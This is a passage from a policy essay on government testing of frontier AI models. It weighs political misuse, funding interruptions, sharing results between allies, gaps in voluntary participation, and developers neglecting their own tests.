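Political control is harder to guard against. A government that controlled a secret test could favour one company or punish another, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The Cato Institute (2026) wrote that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. But the episode also supports having a test, because officials who had committed to a threshold beforehand would find an arbitrary decision harder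 to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the criteria that determine which models the government reviews.

A lapse in government funding can also interrupt testing. During the 2025 government shutdown, NIST suspended its face-recognition tests and stopped answering enquiries, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. The immigration service kept processing most applications because applicants' fees pay for most of its work. Fees from developers could protect AI testing similarly. In the example with 32 tests a year, a fee of $134,000 per test would cover the items. Executive Order 14409 instead relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear.

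Governments are reluctant to show their most sensitive questions even to allies. Britain and the United States have agreed to test models jointly, and the ten members of NAAIMES write guidance together, but neither arrangement requires them to exchange secret items. Countries may be able to share only their results instead. If three countries each tested the same model on 1,000 different private items and the model failed all 3,000, the combined results would show a success rate below 0.1%. Each country would have to trust that the others had used relevant items and made a real effort to draw out the model's ability.

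A voluntary system covers only the developers that cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow. Open-weight models are easier to reach, because anyone can download them. Testers can run them on their own computers, so the developer never sees the questions. The American centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026, according to NIST. But a test after release comes too late to keep the weights private.

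Developers might also rely on the government's test and neglect their own. Suppose a developer's test detects 80% of dangerous models and the government's detects 90%. If their errors are independent, the two tests together miss 2% of dangerous models. If the developer drops its own test, the share missed rises to 10%. AISI considers the science too immature to certify a model as safe from its results, which gives developers a reason to keep testing. A public body could also refuse to run its test until a developer had submitted its own results. The reusable holdout already requires developers to submit their scores, because the public body has to have a score before it can confirm or correct it.
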